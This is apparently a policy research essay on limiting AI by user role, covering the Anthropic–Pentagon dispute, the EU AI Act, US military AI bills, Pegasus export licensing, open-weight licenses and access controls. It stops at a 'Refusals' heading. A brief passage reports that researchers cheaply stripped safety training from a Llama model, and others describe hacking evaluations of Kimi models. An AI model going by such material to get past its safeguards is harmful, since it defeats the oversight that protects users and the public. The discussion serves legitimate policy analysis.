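Switching vendors still takes time. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months even while calling it a threat. A vendor whose model is embedded in military systems can use that delay in negotiations. The department can reduce this dependence by putting several companies' models on one platform, and it has a strong reason to do so after 2026.

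A clear lead in capability helps a vendor more. In April, Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. Within weeks, Amodei was discussing it with senior White House officials, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had begun deploying it. The government evidently valued access to the model more than consistency. It is not clear what usage terms came with Mythos, so the episode shows that a lead brings the customer back, but not that it makes the customer accept the vendor's limits.

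The government's bargaining power came mostly from the threat to Anthropic's business with other customers. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. If Lin's ruling stands, a vendor that refuses the Pentagon's terms risks losing military work but should not also lose its civilian business. If the D.C. Circuit's reading prevails and other agencies adopt it, refusing could become expensive again.

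A city police department cannot designate a company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, and its contract is small. A company can therefore probably hold local police to its usage policy more easily than it can the military, at least where the police cannot easily replace its product. This is odd because local police already face more legal checks, such as warrants, defense lawyers and public trials, than soldiers or intelligence analysts do.

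Developers would have far more power if they all insisted on the same limits. But competitors who agreed on such terms might face antitrust trouble, and the department could switch to an open-weight model and run it itself. Acting together would also weaken the developers' best argument, since they could no longer say, as Anthropic could, that the government had other vendors and so a refusal was not a veto.

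## Can legislation draw the line for AI?

Unlike a vendor's usage policy, a statute still binds an agency that switches to another company's model. A new statute that made some uses of AI illegal would also narrow every contract that allows "all lawful uses". It would meet the Pentagon's main objection to Anthropic's terms, which is that elected officials, not companies, should set the limits.

### What the EU law excludes

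The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, already sorts AI systems partly by role. Article 2(3) excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes," whatever kind of organization uses them. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that public international law is a better framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

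The exclusion also affects developers. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that a European lab that refused a military use would have no regulator to appeal to and would have to rely on its contract.

Police get no such exclusion. The Act bans several practices that matter to them:

- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
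- building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras
- using biometric data, such as faces, to infer people's race, political opinions or sexual orientation
- identifying people by their faces or other biometric data in public places in real time, for law enforcement

Only the ban on real-time identification is a role restriction, since the other bans also apply to private companies. It has exceptions for finding missing people and certain victims, preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must permit the use, and a judge or independent authority must approve it. In an emergency, the police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

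The Act treats other police uses as high-risk, including profiling people during an investigation, judging the reliability of evidence and matching faces in stored footage. The developer of a high-risk system has to test and document it. The police have to keep logs, put trained people in charge and assess the effects on fundamental rights. These duties mostly don't apply to routine office work.

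The bans have applied since February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. For police systems, the new date would be December 2, 2027 at the latest. The original Act gives public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply. So for some time, the bans may be the main limits the Act places on police.

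### One system, moved from the army to the police

Suppose an EU country's army buys a system that identifies people by combining phone records with camera footage. The army uses it abroad to find the members of a sabotage network, so the EU's AI Act doesn't apply. The police then borrow it to look for suspects in the armed robbery of a jewelry shop.

Under Recital 24, a military system that is used for law enforcement, even temporarily, comes under the Act. The police, as the ones using it for the new purpose, must make sure it complies. This may be difficult, because a vendor that built the system for an army did not have to write the documentation the Act requires, and some of what it did write may be classified.

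The rules then depend on what the police do with the system:

- **Matching faces in stored footage.** This is high-risk. To search for a particular suspect, the police need approval from a judge or another authority, at the latest within 48 hours. They don't need it for the first identification of a suspect from evidence of the crime.
- **Profiling possible suspects from phone records.** This is high-risk too.
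- **Looking for the robbers on live street cameras.** The Act bans this unless an exception applies. Armed robbery can qualify, but shoplifting can't.
- **Ranking residents by how likely their personalities make them to rob a shop.** The Act bans this outright.

If the army takes the system back, the exclusion applies again.

This is close to what a role restriction on AI has to do, because the rules change with the purpose while the software stays the same. It also suits Italy's Carabinieri better than a license to the defense ministry would, because a Carabiniere who investigates a burglary is enforcing the law regardless of which ministry employs the officer.

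The rule on borrowed systems has a weak legal basis, however, because it appears in a recital. Courts use recitals to interpret EU law, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself. The binding text probably leads to much the same result, since a system that also serves the police no longer serves "exclusively" military purposes.

The Act is harder to apply if the army keeps the system, runs the search itself and gives the police only a name. If the army searched on behalf of the police, the purpose was law enforcement and the Act should apply, but if the name turned up during a hunt for saboteurs, it probably doesn't. American law has a similar gap, because the military may pass on evidence of crimes that it finds during its own operations.

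The Act also gives vendors a reason to sell separate military versions of their products. A vendor that markets one system to both armies and police must make it comply with the Act, even though the Act does not restrict how the army uses it.

For general-purpose models, the rule on repurposing may matter more. If a police force turns an ordinary chatbot into a tool for profiling suspects, the force takes on the duties that a high-risk system's developer would normally have. This makes sense because the developer of a frontier model can't foresee every use, but few police forces have the staff to carry out those duties.

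### How far does "national security" stretch?

The Act doesn't define national security, and some police work could count as either that or law enforcement. Terrorism, for example, is both a crime and a threat to the state. The Act lets police use live facial recognition to prevent a terrorist attack, which implies that counterterrorism can be law enforcement. An agency that called the same search a national security operation could avoid both the Act and a judge's review. France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, could often choose either label, because it both gathers intelligence and investigates crimes for prosecutors.

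In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security. But that case was about data that phone and internet companies had to keep for the state. The court left measures that a state carries out entirely by itself to national law, and an intelligence agency running its own AI system seems closer to such a measure.

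Anyone challenging the label would first have to find out that an agency had used the system. Police must register many of their high-risk systems in a non-public section of an EU database. Agencies that rely on the exclusion don't have to register their systems at all.

### What Congress has enacted

Congress usually legislates on military AI through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. The fiscal year 2026 version contains nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) in *The NDAA*. Most of the provisions they analyze call for Pentagon reports, committees or frameworks, and none of these provisions restricts the surveillance of Americans.

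One provision requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Under this standard, a commander may judge the situation, deploy the weapon and let it choose its targets without a person approving each shot.

Another provision requires a standard way of assessing the department's AI models by June 2027. The department has to assess only major systems, meaning those with at least 500 users a year. Basumallik and colleagues worry that some of the most powerful systems may have fewer users than that. A system that a small team uses to search Americans' records could be one example.

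The president can change the Pentagon's own rules much faster than Congress can replace them. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the memorandum also replaced a Biden-era directive centered on civil rights and privacy. Under NSPM-11, vendors need the government's approval to disable or modify a model that troops depend on.

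### Slotkin's bill

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, told defense officials at a hearing, "We have really no guidelines for you all, really no law," as quoted in Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill to limit*. She introduced a short bill on March 17, 2026, less than three weeks after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) would prohibit the Defense Department from using AI for the "monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting" of people in the United States without "an individualized, articulable legal basis." The limit would apply "regardless of the origin of the data used." The department also could not use AI solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects.

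The bill would restrict only one agency in one kind of task. An FBI agent or immigration officer could still run the same search that it would bar an Army analyst from running. But the bill would cover the NSA and, unlike OpenAI's contract, protect everyone in the country.

The Pentagon responded to Senator Slotkin's bill by saying that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal and that it has no interest in conducting it. The *AI Guardrails Act* (Senator Slotkin's office, 2026) describes the provision as reinforcing existing protections, which partly concedes the point, but the bill would probably do more. The government thinks it may buy location data without a warrant, and the bill's wording on where data comes from would stop the military from using AI to analyze purchased location data without a reason specific to each person.

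The "legal basis" requirement is the weak point of Slotkin's bill. Police need specific facts that make them suspicious before they stop someone on the street, while the bill requires only a basis in law. The department's lawyers would decide whether that basis exists, and the bill doesn't require them to write it down.

The bill would forbid lethal force by autonomous systems "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision." The defense secretary could waive this ban for up to a year at a time, but could not waive the bill's limit on surveillance. For each waiver, the secretary would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances require it and that the system errs no more often than trained people do.

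### Gillibrand's list

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a much more detailed bill in June. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) lists what the department may not do with AI to a U.S. person in the country:

- identify the person across datasets
- track the person or map his or her routines
- analyze the person's contacts and movements
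- assign a risk score
- keep a watchlist entry or dossier
- select the person for "investigative, operational, or law enforcement attention"

An Army analyst with the phone records, camera sightings and broker data from the earlier example would break one of these bans at almost every step. The ban on selecting people for law enforcement is the closest either bill comes to a role restriction, because it depends on the function the analysis serves.

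The list ends with an exception for activity that federal law expressly authorizes and that has a "lawful and documented predicate," meaning a recorded reason. It is unclear whether this exception covers the whole list or only the last item. If it covers only the last item, military investigators could not use AI to identify an American suspect across two databases even with a warrant, which is surely stricter than Gillibrand intended.

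A broader exception allows AI to identify a "specific, credible, and articulable threat" to the department's personnel, facilities or operations. Immigration agents are not department personnel, so soldiers could not use AI just to protect immigration raids. But when soldiers accompany a raid, as they did in Los Angeles, a threat to the raid is also a threat to them. The exception could then allow them to use AI to analyze people protesting the raid.

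The bill also bars using purchased or leaked data "for the primary purpose of circumventing" legal protections. The word "primary" leaves much the same loophole as "solely" does in the FBI's search rules.

Gillibrand's bill is stronger on oversight. An under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to give written approval for domestic analysis of individuals, after testing and legal review. The department would have to keep logs and normally notify Congress 15 days before first deploying such a system. Most autonomous weapons would need a vote of Congress, with a few exceptions such as missile defense. According to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026), no other senator had joined the bill when Gillibrand announced it, and she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the defense bill.

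### What survived in the defense bill

Slotkin expected her bill to enter the base text of the 2027 defense bill. She told NOTUS that its inclusion would signal agreement between the parties (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*). The Senate Armed Services Committee instead relied mostly on a bill from two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and finished its draft on June 10.

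That draft would write the human-judgment standard into law and define it more precisely. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop an autonomous weapon, and the department would have to keep records of how the weapon selected its targets. AI could not decide to launch a nuclear weapon. However, the draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals, as Liang (2026) explains in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The House committee's version mainly directs the Pentagon to update its directive and gives the Pentagon more discretion over what the directive says.

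The difference probably exists because both parties can accept rules that keep commanders in charge of their weapons. But a limit on searching Americans' data would take power away from the department, and it was also central to the dispute with Anthropic.

Neither version had become law by mid-October. The full House had passed its bill, but only a committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In July, a motion for the Senate to start considering its version failed 50–46 because it needed 60 votes (LegiScan, 2026, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*).

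### Cities and states

Some local laws restrict AI by who uses it. These laws are easy to evade when someone they don't cover is willing to use the AI on a restricted user's behalf. San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using facial recognition in 2019, but the ban did not cover private companies or federal agencies. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and in Austin, Texas, which has a similar ban, had asked neighboring police forces to run face searches for them.

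Maine's 2021 law regulates both facial recognition searches and police requests for them. State and local police may not run facial recognition themselves, but they may ask the FBI or the state's motor vehicle bureau for a search, generally only with probable cause in a serious case. Courts must normally exclude evidence that police obtain in violation of the law, and people affected by a violation can sue.

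| Rule | What it restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on live facial recognition for law enforcement | Role | In force, with exceptions |
| Slotkin's limit on monitoring people in the US | Agency and task | Proposed |
| Gillibrand's ban on selecting people for law enforcement attention | Agency and role | Proposed |
| Senate committee's rules on autonomous weapons | Agency and task | Proposed |
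| San Francisco's ban on facial recognition | User | In force |
| Maine's limits on facial recognition | User and task | In force |

### Statute or contract?

Democratic authority is the best argument for a statute. A legislature can hear from soldiers, police and the people they watch, and voters can remove its members. But a legislature may allow more than a company would. If Congress expressly approved military searches of purchased data, a vendor's usage policy might be the only remaining limit, and a contract clause allowing all lawful uses would remove it.

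A statute is also harder to change quietly. OpenAI and the Pentagon can amend their contract without publishing the new terms, but if Slotkin's bill became law, amending it would require a public vote. However, statutes become outdated. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules on autonomous weapons could expire after one or two years, so that Congress would have to revisit them. Expiry dates may suit technical rules for weapons, but they would be risky for a limit on surveillance, because the protection would lapse if Congress deadlocked.

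A law can give people under surveillance rights they would not have under a vendor's contract. Maine's does, but neither Slotkin's nor Gillibrand's bill would. Even an express right to sue may achieve little. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets people sue over illegal surveillance, but the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2012 that they could not use it to get damages from the government itself. *Laird v. Tatum*, the case about the Army's files, would be another obstacle for anyone who could not show a concrete injury.

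Secrecy weakens statutes almost as much as it weakens contracts. Guariglia (2026), of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warns that secrecy keeps plaintiffs from learning how the government uses AI for surveillance. Congress may not know much more. A Senate bill from April would require a report on AI and on access to intelligence data from which agencies have not yet removed Americans' details (FastDemocracy's *A bill to require a report on the use of artificial intelligence* (2026)). Gillibrand's bill would at least give congressional committees advance notice of new kinds of systems, but they would not learn whose records the military had searched.

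The executive also interprets its own exceptions, whether in a statute or a contract. The best protection is to require prior approval from someone outside the agency, as the EU does for live facial recognition. Slotkin's bill would let the department decide for itself that it had a legal basis, and Gillibrand's would leave approval to one of the department's own senior officials. Requiring a judge's approval would slow the military down, but domestic searches for named people are seldom as urgent as combat decisions, and an emergency exception could cover those that are.

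Congress could also combine the two instruments by requiring vendors to report suspected breaches of the law. Gillibrand's bill already requires contracts to make AI companies report security incidents and worrying model behavior, but it doesn't list illegal surveillance. Adding it would help only if the vendor could see how the military used its model, and Anthropic could not see this.

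## Have end-use licenses kept technology in its permitted role?

Anthropic could rely only on a contract to limit the Pentagon's use of Claude, and it could not see how the department used it. An end-use license also involves the exporting country's government, which can block a sale and punish the seller for breaking the terms. Governments have long required such licenses for police equipment and, more recently, for spyware.

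### How a license works

The exporter applies to its own government for a license, naming the product, the buyer and the intended use. The buyer usually signs a promise to use the product only for that purpose and not to pass it on. Officials check the buyer's record, then refuse the license or grant it, often with conditions. They may later visit the buyer to check on the goods.

Penalties fall mainly on the exporter. Someone who willfully breaks US export law can get up to 20 years in prison. American courts can seldom punish a foreign police force that misuses the goods, so the usual response is to refuse it further exports.

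US export rules on "crime control" goods cover items such as handcuffs, police shields, lie detectors and fingerprint equipment. The Commerce Department generally approves exports unless there is civil disorder in the buyer's country or a risk that the goods will contribute to human rights abuses. In 2020 it extended the human rights test to most other controlled goods. It can also blacklist particular buyers, as it did in 2019 with the police bureau of China's Xinjiang region.

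American export rules don't always separate police from soldiers. One rule restricts sales to "military end users" in China and a few other countries, a term that includes the national police. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a separate category for foreign police and other security agencies, but it doesn't appear to have adopted it.

The EU's dual-use regulation (2021/821) comes closer to a restriction by purpose. Article 5 covers surveillance products that are not on the EU's ordinary control list. An exporter needs a license if the authorities warn it that a product may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the exporter's own checks reveal such a purpose, it must tell the authorities, who decide whether to require a license.

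Article 5 applies only to products "specially designed" for covert surveillance, so it probably doesn't cover a general-purpose AI model. It also covers only exports from the EU, not police use within it. The EU has had trouble enforcing its export rules even on obvious spyware. A European Parliament inquiry (2023) found that spyware was going from EU countries to undemocratic governments "in blatant violation" of those rules.

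### Who licensed Pegasus

Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, secretly takes data from a phone, including messages that encryption would otherwise protect. NSO sells it only to governments, and Israel's defense ministry has to license each sale. Chaim Gelfand, NSO's chief compliance officer, told the European Parliament in June 2022 that each customer promises, both in its contract and in a document for the Israeli government, to use Pegasus only against crime and terrorism (transcript in Meister's *Staatstrojaner Pegasus wird alle 40 Minuten eingesetzt*).

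These conditions restrict what the technology may be used for but barely distinguish between types of agency. NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report* (2021) counted 60 customers in 40 countries. Of the customers, 51 percent were intelligence agencies, 38 percent law enforcement and 11 percent military.

The stated purpose was also vague, because a government can call its critics criminals. In December 2021 Israel published a stricter declaration. Al-Monitor (2021) reports that a seller cannot get an export license unless the buyer signs it. According to The Jerusalem Post, the new version expressly excluded political speech and criticism of a government from the definition of crime. The newspaper also reports that Israel had just cut its list of eligible countries. According to The Independent, Israel could limit or disconnect the system of a country that broke the terms.

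However, The New York Times reported in 2022 that Israel had used Pegasus licenses to win diplomatic support from other countries. A licensing government that benefits from a sale has less reason to look closely at the buyer.

### Who could see the misuse

Gelfand told the parliament that NSO "has no visibility" into how customers use Pegasus. The software keeps a permanent log of the phones it has entered, but the log is stored on the customer's servers. According to a translation published by iLaw (2024), a Thai legal-rights group, an NSO witness testified in a Thai court in 2024 that the company had designed the log so that customers could not alter it, and that NSO could see it only by asking them.

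NSO's investigations therefore depend on the suspected customer's cooperation. When Human Rights Watch (2022) asked who had targeted one of its employees, NSO replied that it had seen no evidence against its "existing" customers, which left open whether a former customer had done it.

Others dispute that NSO sees so little. WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, argued in court in 2024 that NSO operated the spyware itself. On December 2, 2026, Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk said NSO "had full access" to what Poland's previous government collected with Pegasus. *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026) also quotes Amnesty International, which says internal documents show that NSO runs the delivery infrastructure and monitors customers' systems. Tusk was himself a target and is a rival of the party he accuses. NSO has denied such claims for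 years.

If NSO is right, the license relied on customers to report their own misuse. If its critics are right, NSO could have noticed the misuse, but as a foreign company it could also see the results of Poland's secret surveillance. Few governments would knowingly accept that, and governments have much the same objection to AI vendors monitoring classified work.

### How the misuse came to light

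Outsiders discovered most of the known cases. NSO reviewed 12 possible cases of misuse in 2020, and all but one began with reports from journalists, advocacy groups or outside whistleblowers, according to The Jerusalem Post. Gelfand said the company had ended eight contracts, mainly because of press reports (Agence Europe).

One of the largest discoveries came partly by luck in May 2019, when an intern at WhatsApp noticed odd data in messages on the company's servers, in fields that users could not edit. Engineers found that the data made phones download and run code from elsewhere, according to Courthouse News. The attack had targeted about 1,400 people.

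NSO says that less than 0.5 percent of customers' uses of Pegasus over three years led to allegations of misuse. Gelfand put the number of targets at 12,000 to 13,000 a year, so 0.5 percent would be about 60 people a year. The figure also leaves out anyone who never learned their phone was infected, and Gelfand acknowledged that Pegasus is hard to detect.

In the EU, NSO sold to 22 users in 14 countries. The European Parliament found illegitimate use of spyware in at least Poland, Hungary, Greece and Spain, though the spyware was not always NSO's. Notes from Poland (2023) reports that the Parliament's inquiry found Pegasus was part of "a system for the surveillance of the opposition" in Poland. The Polish customer was an anti-corruption bureau with police powers, the kind of agency the license was meant for, so checking the buyer's identity would have revealed nothing wrong.

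### What happened to NSO and its customers

NSO can shut off a customer, and says it suspended or terminated six government customers in 2022 and 2023 and cut ties with one more in 2024, according to *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims*. But it doesn't name them. It stopped selling to two EU governments, and SecurityWeek reports that people widely assume these were Poland and Hungary. A secret penalty does little to deter other governments, and the people under surveillance don't learn that anyone has acted on the misuse.

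The United States imposed a heavier penalty in November 2021 by putting NSO on an export blacklist. American suppliers now need a license to sell to NSO, and officials' default is to refuse (Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021)). A member of the European Parliament told Gelfand that the listing had got NSO into financial trouble. NSO was still on the list in June 2026.

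WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 and won. A jury awarded $167 million in punitive damages, which Judge Phyllis Hamilton found excessive and cut to $4 million (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). In October 2025 she also barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp or its users. NSO had warned that such an order could "force NSO out of business" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). Hamilton refused to suspend the order during NSO's appeal (Mealey's, 2025, *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit*). The appeal appears undecided. The digital-rights group Access Now and ten other organizations have asked the Ninth Circuit to keep the order in place.

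In June 2026 Meta accused NSO of breaking the order with new phishing attempts (The Straits Times, *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO*, 2026). A Meta investigator had found 23 WhatsApp accounts with technical features he associated with NSO. But Meta would not reveal how he had found them, because spyware makers could use the information to avoid detection. Hamilton ruled in October that the evidence was not clear and convincing, and said WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by withholding detail (Smalley, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, 2026). An AI company that detects a forbidden use could face the same choice between proving the breach and keeping its detection methods secret.

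None of this enforced the Israeli license. The lawsuit was about NSO's misuse of WhatsApp's servers, and the money was for WhatsApp, not the people whose phones NSO's customers attacked. In Poland, prosecutors announced in December 2026 that they had charged nine people over the use of Pegasus. The charges are the most direct penalty so far for people on the government's side, and they came only after the governing party lost power in 2023.

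The use of Pegasus in Serbia years after Israel tightened its declaration suggests that the penalties may have changed little. Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) reported that someone had targeted two journalists with Pegasus, the third time in two years that it had found the spyware used against Serbian civil society. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) dated another infection to the winter of 2025–26. In October 2026, researchers found that Pegasus had infected the phone of Vladan Đokić, rector of the University of Belgrade and a supporter of the student protests (Otto, *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom*, 2026). The forensic evidence that the spyware was Pegasus is stronger than the evidence of who operated it.

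The license was better at controlling who could buy Pegasus than what buyers used it for. There is little sign that NSO sold it to private companies, but the limit on purpose failed, and a role restriction on AI would depend on that kind of limit.

### Licenses on downloaded models

An open-weight model also comes with a license, but the developer normally issues it and no government reviews the buyer. Some developers have used these licenses to restrict a model's role. The terms for BLOOM, a model that an international research group released in 2022, barred its use for law enforcement and immigration decisions. Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibit military, warfare and espionage uses.

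Reuters reported on November 1, 2024, that Chinese researchers, some of them from an academy of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a military tool meant to gather and process intelligence and help with operational decisions. Reuters also described a paper on using Llama for "intelligence policing" in China. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorized, but it had no way to take the model back. It is unclear whether ChatBIT was ever more than a research project.

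Three days later, Meta announced an exception to its ban for US agencies working on defense and national security, and for their contractors. It later extended the exception to several allies. Before the first exception, the ban had probably restrained American defense contractors, which Meta could easily sue, more than the Chinese researchers.

The trend since has been toward licenses with no such limits:

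| Model | License at release | Limit on military or police use |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | DeepSeek's own | No military use |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | MIT | None |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Meta's own | No military use or espionage, with exceptions for the US and allies |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba), April 2025 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot), July 2025 | Modified MIT | None |
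| gpt-oss (OpenAI), August 2025 | Apache 2.0 | None, though a short policy requires users to obey the law |

Each release has its own license, so newer models may have different terms. MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard software licenses that let people use the software for any purpose. The usual definition of open source doesn't allow a license to discriminate against any field of work, so a developer can't restrict a model to civilian use and still call it open source in that sense.

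No developer appears to have enforced an open-weight license against a state. To do so, a developer would have to learn of the breach and find a court with jurisdiction over a foreign army. The law is also unsettled on whether copyright protects model weights, which are numbers produced by a computer. Meta's license lets the company terminate a user's rights and demand that the user delete the model, but termination does not disable the user's copy.

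Export blacklists don't solve this either. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a US government panel approved blacklisting DeepSeek, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A listing would restrict American sales to DeepSeek but would not remove DeepSeek's models from computers where people have already downloaded them.

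### Licenses on hosted models

Governments can act much faster against a model that runs on its developer's servers. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that this was the first time a government had enforced export controls against access to a running AI model. The department later exempted some partners, and international access to Fable returned on July 1 with tighter safeguards.

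The order showed that a license requirement can stop a hosted model within days, which no license could do to Llama. But it also cut off many users to whom the government had no objection. Nationality is also easier to verify than the purpose of a request, because passports record it.

| What the licensor wants to do | Hosted by the developer | Downloaded by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Check the user | Before access, and again later | At the first download, if at all |
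| See how the user applies the model | Possible, unless the contract prevents it | Only if the user or someone else reveals it |
| Change the terms | As far as the contract allows | For new versions only |
| Stop misuse | Cut off access | Demand deletion and perhaps sue |

A closed model on a government's classified system falls between an openly released model and an ordinary hosted service. Once the Pentagon had Claude, Anthropic's position was closer to Meta's with Llama than to that of a company running a hosted service, and its main remaining power was to withhold the next version.

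### Proposals to license access

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes sorting AI systems into three tiers. Models for learning would be open to everyone, and models for research would require registration and other controls that increase with capability. The most powerful models, including those for defense, would be available only to vetted organizations, through hosted services that record each user's identity and can cut off access. Nobody could download these models' weights. National AI safety institutes or similar bodies would run the system.

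A model's tier would depend on its capability, its autonomy, the field it serves, and its declared purpose and safety record. The model would go in the highest tier that any of these indicated, so a developer couldn't escape the controls by calling a powerful model a teaching aid. This sensibly addresses a weakness in Article 5 and the Pegasus license, which both rely heavily on the parties' stated purposes.

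Toh and Jain's best argument against downloadable frontier models is that users can remove a model's safeguards once they have downloaded it. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for less than $200. If a developer trained such a model to refuse to help with policing, that refusal would probably be just as easy to remove.

Their proposal would do less to separate military and police uses. An army and a police force could both qualify for the top tier, and nothing in the tiers would stop either from doing the other's work. A license could list each agency's permitted functions, but someone independent would have to read the logs to check compliance. A national safety institute would be checking its own government's army, which might be even harder than it is for Israel to check a valuable foreign customer.

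There are also legal obstacles to requiring US government approval before a company releases a model. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that Congress would have to pass a new law, and that the procedures agencies must follow may be too slow for AI. It also argues that such a requirement could survive a free speech challenge, because the First Amendment probably doesn't protect model weights. In 2024 a Commerce Department agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, which let researchers inspect a model and users keep their data private.

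The largest problem with licensing is that other countries would have to agree to it. In a joint test in July 2026, British and American evaluators had Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, attempt a simulated attack on a company network. It succeeded in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. Strict licensing of frontier models might preserve that gap in hacking for a while. But linking phone records to addresses takes far less skill than breaking into a network, so a police force refused a license for a frontier model could probably do it with an open-weight model it had already downloaded.

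## Can technical controls tell which role a model is serving?

An Army analyst and a city detective can give a model the same phone records, type the same question and get the same list of names. They act under different authorities and want the list for different purposes, but neither difference has to appear in the request. A control meant to enforce a role restriction therefore has to rely on other evidence of the role, such as the user's account, the data or case records.

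*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes the same difficulty in biology. A vaccine researcher and someone who wants to cause harm might both ask which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A system that checks only the text has to treat them alike. Wybitul proposes checking the topic of the answer together with the user's verified credentials. Moderately risky topics might require an ID check, and the riskiest might require a biosafety certificate.

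Checking users' credentials works better for biology than for policing. A biosafety certificate is decent evidence that its holder has a good reason to ask about viruses. A police badge shows that an officer may investigate crimes, but not that a particular search is part of an investigation.

### Accounts and separate deployments

An account linked to an official ID records who sent a request and who employs that person. This is enough to enforce a restriction by user, such as OpenAI's exclusion of the NSA. Wybitul puts the cost of an ordinary identity check at under $2 per user. A restriction by user is also a rough substitute for a restriction by role when an agency has only one role, but it works badly for agencies with more than one, such as the FBI and Italy's Carabinieri.

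The National Guard is an even harder case because a soldier can serve under the governor one day and the president the next, and the Posse Comitatus Act applies only under the president. A soldier's account could reflect this change if the Guard updated each soldier's legal status immediately, but someone would still have to program what each status allows.

Separate deployments give soldiers and police their own copies of a model on their own networks, so the police copy cannot search files that exist only on the Army's network. But a soldier can still phone a detective and pass on an answer from the Army's copy. A single military deployment also serves many purposes. Anthropic lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the ways the Department of War uses Claude. If the same military analysts look for spies abroad and for threats at home, putting the police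 on another network does not keep those tasks apart.

### Models made for one customer

A developer can also train a different model for each kind of customer. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Claude Gov has different safeguards from Anthropic's civilian models and can analyze documents marked "Top Secret." Such training mostly makes a model more useful to its customer, but a developer could also use it to leave out a capability.

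Wybitul considers separate models very robust, because a model cannot reveal knowledge it doesn't have, but impractical if a company needs dozens of versions. Wybitul's alternative, which is still theoretical, is a single model with small expert modules. Each module holds the knowledge of one sensitive field and works only for users with the right credentials.

Removing material from a model's training limits what the model can do, whichever role it serves. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, and said it had removed material on cyberattacks from the training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, the released version solved 81 percent, and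 the older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent.

The removal therefore doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) finds it unusual for a company to explain so frankly how it weakened its own product.

Moonshot did not need to know anything about its users to do this, and every downloaded copy has the limit. But the limit affects an army's cyber defenders as much as a police force or a criminal. To restrict the model by role, Moonshot would have to give the defenders the 90.5 percent version and the police the 81 percent version, which it cannot do with a model that anyone may download.

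For surveillance, even a limit on capability would be hard to design. Matching a phone's location at night to an address takes much the same skills as planning delivery routes, and a model without those skills would be of little use to anybody.

### Refusals

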